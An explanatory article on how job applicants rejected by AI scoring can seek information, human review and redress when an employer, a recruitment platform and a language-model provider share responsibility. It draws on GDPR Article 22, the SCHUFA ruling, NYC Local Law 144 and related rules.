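# Seeking redress for an AI decision when several firms stand behind it

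## Who stands between the harmed person and the model

Redress for an AI decision means stopping, correcting or compensating for the harm it did to a person, or preventing a repetition. Employers, banks, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to sort job applications, grant loans, check benefit claims and close accounts, and some of the resulting decisions are wrong. Depending on the country and the kind of decision, the person affected may be able to ask for reasons, have a human review the decision, appeal, complain to a regulator or sue. Each route requires an organisation that can do what the person asks.

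Finding that organisation was simpler when the body that made the decision also ran the software. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how companies with the data, staff and computing power to build advanced AI models now sell access to them over the internet, and how other companies use that access to build and sell their own products. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a product to make decisions about people. The platform is the firm that builds and sells the product, and the model provider is the company whose general-purpose model the product is built on. Together with any data suppliers, they form a deployment chain, in which "upstream" means towards the model provider and "downstream" means towards the affected person.

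### One rejected application

Suppose someone applies for a job as a payroll administrator at a logistics company. The company collects applications through a rented recruitment platform. For each application, the platform sends the CV text, the job description and written instructions to a third company's large language model, which returns a score from 0 to 100. The employer has set the platform to reject everyone below 70. The applicant, who spent fourteen months out of work caring for a parent, scores 64 and receives a rejection email in the employer's name the same evening, though no recruiter has opened the application.

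The case is invented, but real recruitment platforms also rely on outside AI suppliers. Greenhouse lists OpenAI as a host of large language models, and lets its customers switch the AI features off. Workable lists both OpenAI and Microsoft Azure for "AI model inference" (running a finished model on new input). Pinpoint lists Anthropic for AI tooling and a separate company, Affinda, for extracting information from CVs. These lists show who supplies whom, but not whether any of the three platforms rejects people automatically. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. The employers volunteered, so the finding can't reliably show how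 common this is among employers in general.

| Firm | What it knows about the applicant | What it controls | What it can change | Its contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (deployer) | The application, the score, the outcome | The job criteria, the cut-off, whether a recruiter looks before a rejection goes out | This rejection, and its own settings | With the platform |
| Recruitment platform | The application, the score, and any logs it keeps of how the score arose | The instructions to the model, the choice of model and version | The scoring method, for all its customers | With the employer and the model provider |
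| Model provider | The text of the CV as it passes through, but not what the employer did next | The model's training and updates | The model, for everyone who builds on it | With the platform |

The applicant has no contract with the employer, the platform or the model provider. The employer can quickly reverse the rejection, but if the low score came from how the model treats career gaps, the employer cannot address the cause. The model provider could, but it cannot put an applicant back on a shortlist and has no reason to know that one was removed. The platform probably holds the best technical record of what happened, but the applicant may never have heard of the platform.

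### Four forms of redress

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible responses to a harm into the four types named in its title. In recourse, either the responsible party or the harmed party acts to halt the harm. Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the person to their earlier position. Reparation compensates for the harm, and prevention stops it from occurring.

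For the applicant, recourse would mean that the employer suspends the automatic cut-off and holds the vacancy open while it looks into the score. Repair would mean that a recruiter reads the application and, if it is good enough, moves it to the interview stage. Reparation would be a payment for the lost chance of the job. Prevention comes too late for this applicant but could help the next one. For example, the platform might test how each new version of the model scores CVs with career gaps before using it on real people. Only repair has a deadline here, because once somebody else has started the job, there may be no vacancy left for the applicant.

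Computer scientists mostly use "recourse" in a narrower sense, to mean advice on what a person could change about themselves, such as gaining another year of experience, to get a different decision next time. This algorithmic recourse takes the original decision as correct. It is easy to confuse with contestation, such as an appeal, which challenges a decision as wrong to get someone to review and reverse it.

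Hopkins and colleagues argue that redress in a chain of firms must be technically and legally achievable, and that the firms whose cooperation it needs must agree to it or come under enough pressure to accept it. They use a hypothetical health care case to examine how market structure affects both conditions. A hospital uses a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model draws on electronic health records, which include doctors' dictation transcribed by another company's voice-to-text model. That company releases an update that is better on average but worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. In some hospitals the sepsis scores go wrong, doctors respond too slowly to high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The maker of that product may not know that the voice-to-text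 company exists.

Where a single firm owns the whole chain, the fault should be easier to find and fix, because that firm can see every component and compare versions. But it has little incentive to admit fault or pay, and a hospital that wants to leave has to replace everything at once. If one company controls all the models but the records system is independent, the records firm stands between the hospital and the models and can notice when a model's behaviour changes. The hospital may still have to give up the whole bundle of models to get rid of the faulty one. In an open market of small firms, the hospital can quickly switch to another sepsis product, and competition makes refunds and discounts likely. But switching achieves nothing if the new product depends on the same voice-to-text model. Lawsuits in this market are relatively straightforward if everyone knows who supplied what, but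 without disclosure standards they may not.

The paper's argument is theoretical and is not based on interviews, surveys or fieldwork, as the paper states. It also applies only partly to hiring. The recruitment platform is in much the same position as the independent records firm because it can see both the model's output and how the employer uses it, so it is the natural place to look for early detection. The two cases differ more in bargaining power. In health care, the hospital has little where one firm controls the models or the whole chain, and a good deal in an open market. Either way, the hospital pays for the product and suffers when the product fails, so it has a reason to use whatever bargaining power it has. An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant will usually not notice, because it hires someone else. The applicant does notice, but is not a customer of any of these firms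 and so cannot put pressure on them by cancelling a subscription.

### From many hands to many firms

Thompson (1980) described part of this difficulty in government as the problem of "many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that each official should still be held responsible according to what they caused and what they willed, and that their excuses should be examined one at a time.

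Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out the levels at which it arises. In companies that produce software, no one person answers for every decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and add code from outside. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable, and on hardware, which can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning adds a further layer, because a firm can now build on a ready-made model that is also the work of many hands. The makers design the model for general use and the buyer applies it to something specific, and harm can arise from the mismatch. Cooper and colleagues think the makers may be partly to blame if they left the intended use vague. They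 also regard tracing this kind of harm as "an addressable technical challenge", a more hopeful view than that of much of the later literature.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that the older picture, in which someone eventually assembled the parts into a product and possessed it, no longer fits. In a chain of online services, each firm keeps running its own part on machines it controls, and can change that part after the sale. Data and contracts connect the firms, usually on the bigger supplier's standard terms. Responsibility is divided along the same lines, so typically nobody controls the whole chain. The chain may also differ from one use to the next, since one system's output can determine which system receives the data next.

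Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may have no means of finding out who is beyond them. The logistics company knows its platform and may know the model provider's name, but it is unlikely to know who collected or labelled the data behind the model. The model provider knows the platform as an account that pays for its requests and may never learn that the logistics company exists. Assessing the risk to applicants requires knowing both how the model was made and how the employer uses it, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. They base this conclusion on how the services work, not on a count of firms.

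Outsiders do not see much further. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. It is probably the fullest map of its kind, but the authors warn that public documents omit private deals. They started their search from 36 large model providers, and coverage is densest around those. Such a map has sparser coverage of links like the one between a mid-sized employer and its recruitment software.

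### How each firm can truthfully blame another

Suppose the model provider retired an old version of its model three weeks before the rejection, and the platform moved to the new one. The new version scores CVs with a long career gap about eight points lower. This applicant would have scored 72 under the old version and passed.

The employer can say that it did not design the scoring and that nobody told it about the change. The platform can say that its instructions never mentioned career gaps, and that the employer chose the cut-off of 70 and chose to reject people without reading their applications. The model provider can say that it sells a general-purpose model, that the new version is better overall, and that it has never rejected anyone for a job. All of these statements are true, but the applicant would have got through if the cut-off had been 60, if the platform had instructed the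 model to ignore career gaps, or if the old version of the model had still been in use.

Hopkins and colleagues describe the harmed person being passed from one support channel to another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the problem "accountability fragmentation" and explains why it need not involve bad faith. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only once somebody uses the system. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Each party in the example bears some responsibility on that test. The employer controlled the cut-off, the platform could have tried the new version on old applications first, and the model provider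 was best placed to know what it had changed.

From this, the applicant still cannot tell whom to write to. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop on challenging AI along the whole chain, leaves open who has to respond when several firms produced the disputed output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists this among the policy decisions that must be made before any appeal process can operate. The law has already made part of that decision, but in two sets of terms that do not match.

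### Controller, processor and "provider"

Data protection law in the EU and the UK distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf and only on its instructions. The controller owes the applicant most of the duties the law imposes. For the decision about the job, the employer is normally the controller, with the platform as its processor and the model provider as a "sub-processor", meaning a processor engaged by another processor. The supplier lists of Greenhouse, Workable and Pinpoint are lists of sub-processors.

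One firm can be both a processor and a controller. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), which reports on audits of companies that develop or supply such tools, a platform that scores candidates on an employer's instructions is a processor for that task. If it also uses the candidates' data to improve a central model that serves all its customers, it is a controller for that use, regardless of the contract's terms. The auditors found several suppliers that had wrongly classed themselves as processors, and some that had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters. One supplier had built a database of potential candidates from public profiles before it had any client to take instructions from, and still called itself a processor. Suppliers also could not always show that employers had agreed in writing to new sub-processors, so a model provider could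 in principle join the chain without the employer's clear approval. The audits excluded generative AI, so they are evidence about recruitment platforms in general and not about tools built on language models.

Cobbe and colleagues object that the labels misdescribe who has the power. The employer may be a small company with no access to the model and no say in how it works, yet it counts as the party in charge, and the far larger firm upstream counts as its subordinate. The EU's Court of Justice gives more weight to who actually controls what than to the contract, but someone has to sue or persuade a regulator to investigate before those facts are examined.

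The EU's AI Act uses different terms. In this example, the "provider" of the high-risk AI system is the recruitment platform, not the company that trained the language model, and the "deployer" is the employer. (The draft that Cobbe and colleagues discuss called the deployer the "user".) The roles can shift under the Act too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a downstream firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An employer that rebuilt the platform's scoring for its own purposes could therefore take on the platform's duties, including some that concern a model it has never been able to inspect.

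## Finding out that AI was used and who supplied it

The rejection email does not mention the score, the platform or the language model, and many rejected applicants get no reply at all. Applicants who do not know that software scored them have no reason to ask for a human review, and without the platform's name they cannot ask what records it holds. A fast reply is only weak evidence of AI, because a recruiter may work evenings or the employer may use a plain filter, such as a question about work permits. Applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a recruitment platform, face the same difficulty in proving that software scored them.

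### Who has to tell the applicant

Several laws require someone, nearly always the employer, to tell applicants about automated decisions or about who receives their data. The employer seldom has to name its suppliers.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must give notice | Must the notice name the platform or model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | May 2018 | The controller, normally the employer | It must give recipients of the data "or categories of recipients", so names are optional |
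| EU AI Act, Articles 26(7) and 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | The deployer | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | The employer or employment agency | No, though a published audit often names the platform |
| California, automated decision-making rules | 1 January 2027 | The business using the tool | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | The organisation using the tool | Not among the main required items, but the applicant can ask for more about the tool |

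The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the UK has its own version. Article 13 applies when people supply their own data, as the applicant did by uploading a CV. Article 14 applies when an organisation gets the data elsewhere, such as from a public profile. The organisation then normally has up to a month to give the notice, which must also include where the data came from. A "recipient" is anyone who receives the data, including a processor, so the platform and the model provider both count. But an employer can satisfy the wording without naming either firm, by using a phrase such as "providers of recruitment software".

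The GDPR's duty to mention automated decisions covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An employer that thinks a recruiter's quick glance counts as meaningful involvement will not mention automated decisions in its privacy notice. The passage on recipients is therefore worth reading even if the notice never mentions AI.

The AI Act's duty will be more direct. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Systems that filter job applications are high-risk. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives about such a system, which helps an employee seeking promotion but not an outside applicant. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both duties to December 2027. If a private employer's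 system is already on the market by then, the duties will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is open to argument whether a platform's move to a new version of its language model counts as such a change.

Even a willing employer can tell an applicant only what it knows. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine a recruitment platform whose system is built on another company's model. They argue that the model provider may not give the platform enough technical information, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system and ultimately affects the applicant. The amended AI Act will require the platform and the model provider to agree in writing what information and technical access the platform gets. The provision doesn't give the applicant a right to see the agreement, but it means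 the platform will have a record of the model provider's name.

California requires a business to give notice before it uses the tool. The notice must explain the tool's purpose, how the tool uses personal information, and the person's rights to opt out and to obtain access. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects this limit will exclude many automated systems.

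According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. The new law applies when a tool "materially influence[s]" an important decision. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, from the human resources publisher Brightmine, explains that after an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the tool's role and the rights to correct data and seek human review. It must also offer a simple way to request more information about the tool and its data, which an applicant can use to ask for the supplier's name.

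How much that will achieve is uncertain. The implementing rules were still an interim draft in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Attorney General had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of such tools are exempt. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so an applicant who gets no notice cannot sue over the missing notice.

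### What happened in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to notify candidates if they use software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers must also commission an independent bias audit of the software every year and publish a summary. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and tell candidates how to request an alternative process, although the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

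Under the city's rules, the law applies only when the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If the logistics company were in New York, its automatic rejection of everyone below 70 would meet the first condition. If recruiters read every application and treated the score as one factor among several, the same software could fall outside the law. The employer decides whether the law applies, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

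For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to half an hour per employer. After checking the results, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City.

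The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs is out of scope. An employer may also email its notice after someone applies, which the students could not see because they submitted no applications. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing notice is a breach. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouse or retail work. For an applicant, a missing notice is therefore no evidence that a human made the decision. A few employers also gave applicants the misleading assurance that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to take a tool outside the law.

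Employers have a reason to avoid disclosure, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while an audit with bad figures could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer's published audit may reveal which hiring platform it uses. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) identifies 22 vendors of hiring tools from 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published up to November 2024. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington described tools made by HireVue. But in 62% of the audits the researchers could not identify the job, and in 86% they could not tell when the tool was first used, so an applicant may learn that an employer has used HireVue but not whether HireVue scored their own application. The researchers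 found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also noticed new audits replacing old ones at the same web address, so an applicant who finds one should save a copy.

The figures in an audit are less informative about an individual case. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common US warning sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and showed how much missing data could change the rest. Suppose another 100 applicants had not stated their sex and all were women. The ratio would be 0.4 if none of them advanced (40 of 200 women) and 1.4 if all did (140 of 200). Under such extreme assumptions,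 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, and under a milder one, 28% could. Employers may also pool data with other users of the same tool, so an audit may contain little or nothing about the employer that posts it. Since the law requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity, an audit would not detect a penalty for career gaps.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended on complaints, but the people affected mostly could not know they had grounds for one. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the details. Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and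 found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department accepted most of the recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a commissioner who had made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Complaining to the department is now more promising for applicants who know that they have grounds to do so.

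### Asking in writing

In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of the GDPR lets applicants ask a controller for a copy of their data and for information about its use, without waiting for a notice. The request is free and needs no special form.

The applicant can make the request more precise by first finding the platform's name, which is often in the web address of the application form and may also be in the sender's address on the confirmation email. The platform's public list of sub-processors may then show which companies supply its language models. The list covers all the platform's customers, so it gives likely names but not proof. The applicant should save the job advert, the privacy notice and the emails, with their times.

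The request goes to the employer, as the controller, and to its data protection officer if the privacy notice lists one. It should ask for:

1. every score, ranking, label and note about the application, with dates and times;
2. the name of each company that received any of the data, including processors and sub-processors, and what each company did with the data;
3. the source of any data that the applicant did not supply;
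4. the name and version of the system that assessed the application, and of any language model behind it;
5. whether a person read the application before the rejection, and how any automated decision was made.

The question about recipients has the strongest legal support. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria's postal service, which had answered an access request by describing its business customers only in general terms. The court held that a person can insist on the recipients' actual identities, unless the controller cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but the High Court in London took the same view in *Harrison v Cameron* (2024), though it let the company in that case withhold names to protect the people concerned. The GDPR gives no express right to a product's name or version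 number, so an employer may refuse the fourth item. The companies' names and a description of what each one did will usually be enough to continue.

The employer has one month to answer. It can take up to two more if the request is complex or the applicant has made several, but it must tell the applicant within the first month and explain why. Someone else could start the job in that time, and the employer may routinely delete unsuccessful applications after a few months, so it makes sense to send the request soon after the rejection and ask the employer to preserve the records, including those on the platform.

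Options are more limited outside Europe. In New York City, Local Law 144 lets a candidate ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from. The employer has 30 days to reply if its website does not already give the answer. The employer can answer both questions without naming the platform.

### When each firm points to the other

The employer may reply that the platform handles all candidate data, while the platform replies that it only follows the employer's instructions. For the scoring, the platform is normally right, which makes the employer the controller and the platform its processor. A controller remains responsible for answering even if a processor holds the records, and the processor must help. The applicant can send the platform's reply to the employer and ask it to obtain the missing items. The employer should be able to get the model provider's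 name, because a processor needs the controller's authorisation before using a sub-processor. The paperwork may be missing, though, as the ICO's auditors found at some recruitment suppliers.

The platform must still answer the applicant directly about any use of the data that makes it a controller too, such as improving its central model. The applicant should therefore write to the platform separately, asking whether it uses the data for its own purposes and asking it to forward the rest of the request to the employer. If the two firms decided together why and how to use the data, they are joint controllers, and the applicant can pursue either regardless of their contract.

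Writing to the model provider at this stage is rarely worthwhile. The provider may have already deleted the CV text, and it probably files its records under the platform's account rather than applicants' names. If it cannot tell which records belong to the applicant, the GDPR does not oblige it to gather more data to find out.

Each letter should ask whether the firm is acting as a controller or a processor, and for which use of the data. If the deadline passes and each firm still names the other, the applicant can send both replies to the data protection regulator, which can require the firms to produce the contract between them.

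## When the law gives a right to human review

Even if the employer fully explains what happened, the applicant needs a separate right to have someone reconsider the rejection. In the EU, this right comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Two people rejected for the same job can therefore have different rights, depending on whether a recruiter read their applications.

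### What Article 22 requires

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they would do a job.

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most argument. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count. The guidelines therefore prevent an employer from escaping Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on every rejection, which a literal reading of "solely" would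 allow.

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as the loss of a statutory benefit. A job rejection usually takes away no existing legal right, so the applicant has to rely on the phrase "similarly significant". That is not difficult, because the GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It is less clear whether software significantly affects an applicant by moving them from tenth to fortieth on a list that a recruiter then reads in full.

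Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the controller. The guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically. The argument for necessity is weaker when there are fewer applications. At two minutes each, one recruiter would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to review 20,000 applications, but about 67 hours, or less than two weeks, to review 2,000.

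An automated decision is also allowed if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. An employer that relies on this exception must point to a specific law, because a general freedom to choose its own staff is not enough. The remaining exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. An applicant who has to tick a box to submit the form has little real choice, so employers can seldom rely on consent unless they offer another way to apply.

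When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that at least let the applicant obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership. The employer normally has one month to respond, the same deadline as for a request for data.

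The safeguards in Article 22(3) formally apply to decisions that fall under the contract or consent exception. If no exception applies, the automated rejection was unlawful from the start, but Article 22(3) does not expressly provide for a review of it. It therefore makes sense for the applicant to argue in the same letter that no exception applied and that, if one did, the employer owes the applicant a human review.

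### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 was written as if one organisation both ran the software and made the decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to apply it to two organisations that split these roles.

SCHUFA is a German credit information agency. It calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a person the judgment calls OQ, a lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

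OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then challenged the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, so the case was formally between OQ and the state of Hesse, with SCHUFA as an intervening party. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, even though a different company refused the loan.

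The Court of Justice was concerned about what would happen if SCHUFA's credit score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would not be making an automated decision, so it would not have to explain one. The bank might be making one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The person would then have a right to an explanation only from a company that was unable to give it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and read the word "decision" broadly to close it.

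The Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, but did not set a percentage above which reliance becomes strong. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. SCHUFA, the credit agency, therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether the German law on credit scoring provided a valid one, and the Court of Justice left it to decide that question.

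The ruling helps people most in getting information about a decision, and the Court's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* added detail on what an explanation must contain. It helps them less in changing the outcome. If a member of SCHUFA's staff reviews and corrects a score, the applicant still needs the bank to reopen the loan application. Someone in OQ's position may therefore need a review from SCHUFA and then another from the bank.

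### Who decided about 2,000 applicants

Suppose the logistics company received 2,000 applications for the payroll job. The platform scored all of them and automatically rejected 1,700 people who scored below 70, including the applicant who scored 64. A recruiter read the other 300 applications, invited 30 people to interview and rejected 270. The company can truthfully say that a human chose everyone it interviewed, although no human took part in 1,700 of its 1,970 rejections, or 86%.

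The employer made its own automated decision about the 1,700 applicants, because it chose the cut-off and had the platform send rejections in the employer's name. Those rejections don't become human decisions just because a manager set the cut-off. The manager made a general rule before seeing any applications, and nobody considered whether it gave a sensible result for a payroll administrator who had spent fourteen months caring for a parent. Having a recruiter read a sample of 50 applications doesn't solve this either, because the other 1,650 decisions would still be fully automated.

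The SCHUFA ruling adds little to the applicant's case against this employer, but it matters if the platform is more than the employer's processor. Some platforms build their own profiles of candidates and offer the same "fit score" to many employers, much as SCHUFA offers credit scores to many banks. Such a platform is itself a controller. If employers draw strongly on its score, the platform needs its own exception and owes candidates the safeguards. The ICO's auditors found a similar case in the UK, where a supplier had built a candidate database before it had any clients, but the SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts.

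When a platform scores applications only on the employer's instructions, the employer is the controller and the platform is a processor. Article 22(3) places its duties on the controller, so the employer has to provide the human review and get the necessary information from the platform. The gap that worried the Court of Justice should be narrower here, because a processor must help the controller respond to people who exercise their rights. However, the platform may still be unable to explain the score.

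The 300 are harder to classify. If the recruiter reads each CV for two minutes, ten hours in all, and sometimes invites a candidate who scored 74 ahead of one who scored 91, the recruiter is clearly making the decisions. If the recruiter instead opens a list sorted by score, spends twenty seconds on each person, 100 minutes in all, and invites the top 30, the result is the same as if nobody had looked. High agreement between the recruiter's choices and the scores is a reason to ask how long the recruiter spent, what the recruiter could see, and how often the recruiter departed from the ranking. It doesn't prove that the review was a token one, since a careful reader will often reach the same result as a good scoring system.

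The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked questions of this kind in April 2023, when it decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts because its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply, because specialist staff in Kraków investigated such cases before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not provided evidence of the staff's qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had properly discussed the allegations with the drivers before Uber closed their accounts.

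In the second Uber judgment, the court held that automatically matching drivers with passengers and calculating fares could affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Ola judgment took a similar approach to scores that estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud.

These are Dutch judgments about people who already worked through an app, so they do not bind a court hearing a recruitment case in another country. Their most useful point for a job applicant is that the court expected Uber to support with evidence its claim that humans had taken part, since the drivers could not have known what happened inside Uber's office. A rejected applicant can likewise ask an employer who reviewed the application, what that person knew, and whether they could have reached a different result.

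SCHUFA may also help the 270 people whom the recruiter rejected. An employer might argue that the platform's score was only preparation and that the recruiter made the decision, but the Court of Justice refused to separate those steps when different companies carried them out. It would be odd to let one employer separate them within its own recruitment process if the recruiter draws strongly on the score. This is an inference from the judgment, and an employer could reply that the Court was closing a gap that arises between two controllers and does not exist here.

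### Whether the ruling reaches the model provider

The model provider is one step further from the applicant than SCHUFA was from OQ. In the payroll example, the language model itself returns the score, and the employer rejects everyone below 70. The wording of the SCHUFA judgment, taken alone, would seem to cover the model provider, because it automatically produces a number on which another company draws strongly.

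The model provider's role differs from SCHUFA's, which counts against treating them alike. SCHUFA chose which characteristics to use, built its own database and sold the result as an assessment of creditworthiness. The model provider receives a CV with instructions written by the platform and returns whatever kind of answer they specify. It does not know the cut-off. For this task it is normally a sub-processor, and Article 22 does not oblige a sub-processor to offer people human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling does not deal with a supplier in this position, and applying it to one would extend it considerably.

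The case is weaker still when the model supplies only part of the score. Suppose the platform calculates 30% of the score from the model's rating and the rest from its own rules. If a new version of the model rates CVs with career gaps eight points lower, their final scores fall by only 2.4 points. Only applicants who would otherwise have scored at least 70 but less than 72.4 would lose their place because of the change. The model is decisive for those few applicants, but the employer's decisions as a whole don't draw strongly on it.

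A model provider that sold a ready-made hiring score, based on its own criteria and for its own purposes, would look much more like SCHUFA. Otherwise, the applicant can claim human review only from the employer or, at most, the platform. This limit matters less than it may seem, because the model provider could not offer the applicant an interview.

### Rights of review in other laws

Other laws set different conditions for human review. Some cover decisions in which a human took part, and one lets an employer avoid offering a review.

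| Law | When the right arises | What the person can get | Does it help the payroll applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Yes, as one of the 1,700 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | The same, plus information about the decision | Yes, as one of the 1,700 |
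| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | An automated system took or supported a decision about someone who works through a labour platform | An explanation, a contact person and a written reply to a request for review | No |
| California, automated decision-making rules | Technology replaced or substantially replaced human decision-making | An opt-out or a human appeal, subject to exceptions | Perhaps not, because of an exception for hiring |
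| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A tool materially influenced an unfavourable decision | Correction of data and human review | Yes, from 2027, if the law covers the employer |

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make an automated decision with ordinary personal data. If it has a lawful ground for using the data, it can reject all 1,700 applicants automatically. It must then tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An applicant in the UK would therefore now argue that the employer failed to provide these safeguards, rather than that it was not allowed to automate the rejection.

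Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. That should help the 270 if the recruiter mostly followed the ranking. Under Article 22D, though, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could later narrow or widen the right without a new Act.

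The UK kept a stricter rule, in Article 22B, for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. This rule could matter a lot for language models, which typically receive the whole text of a CV. If an applicant explains a career gap by mentioning an illness, the employer may struggle to show that the illness did not affect the score. An older system that extracted only job titles and dates would not raise this problem.

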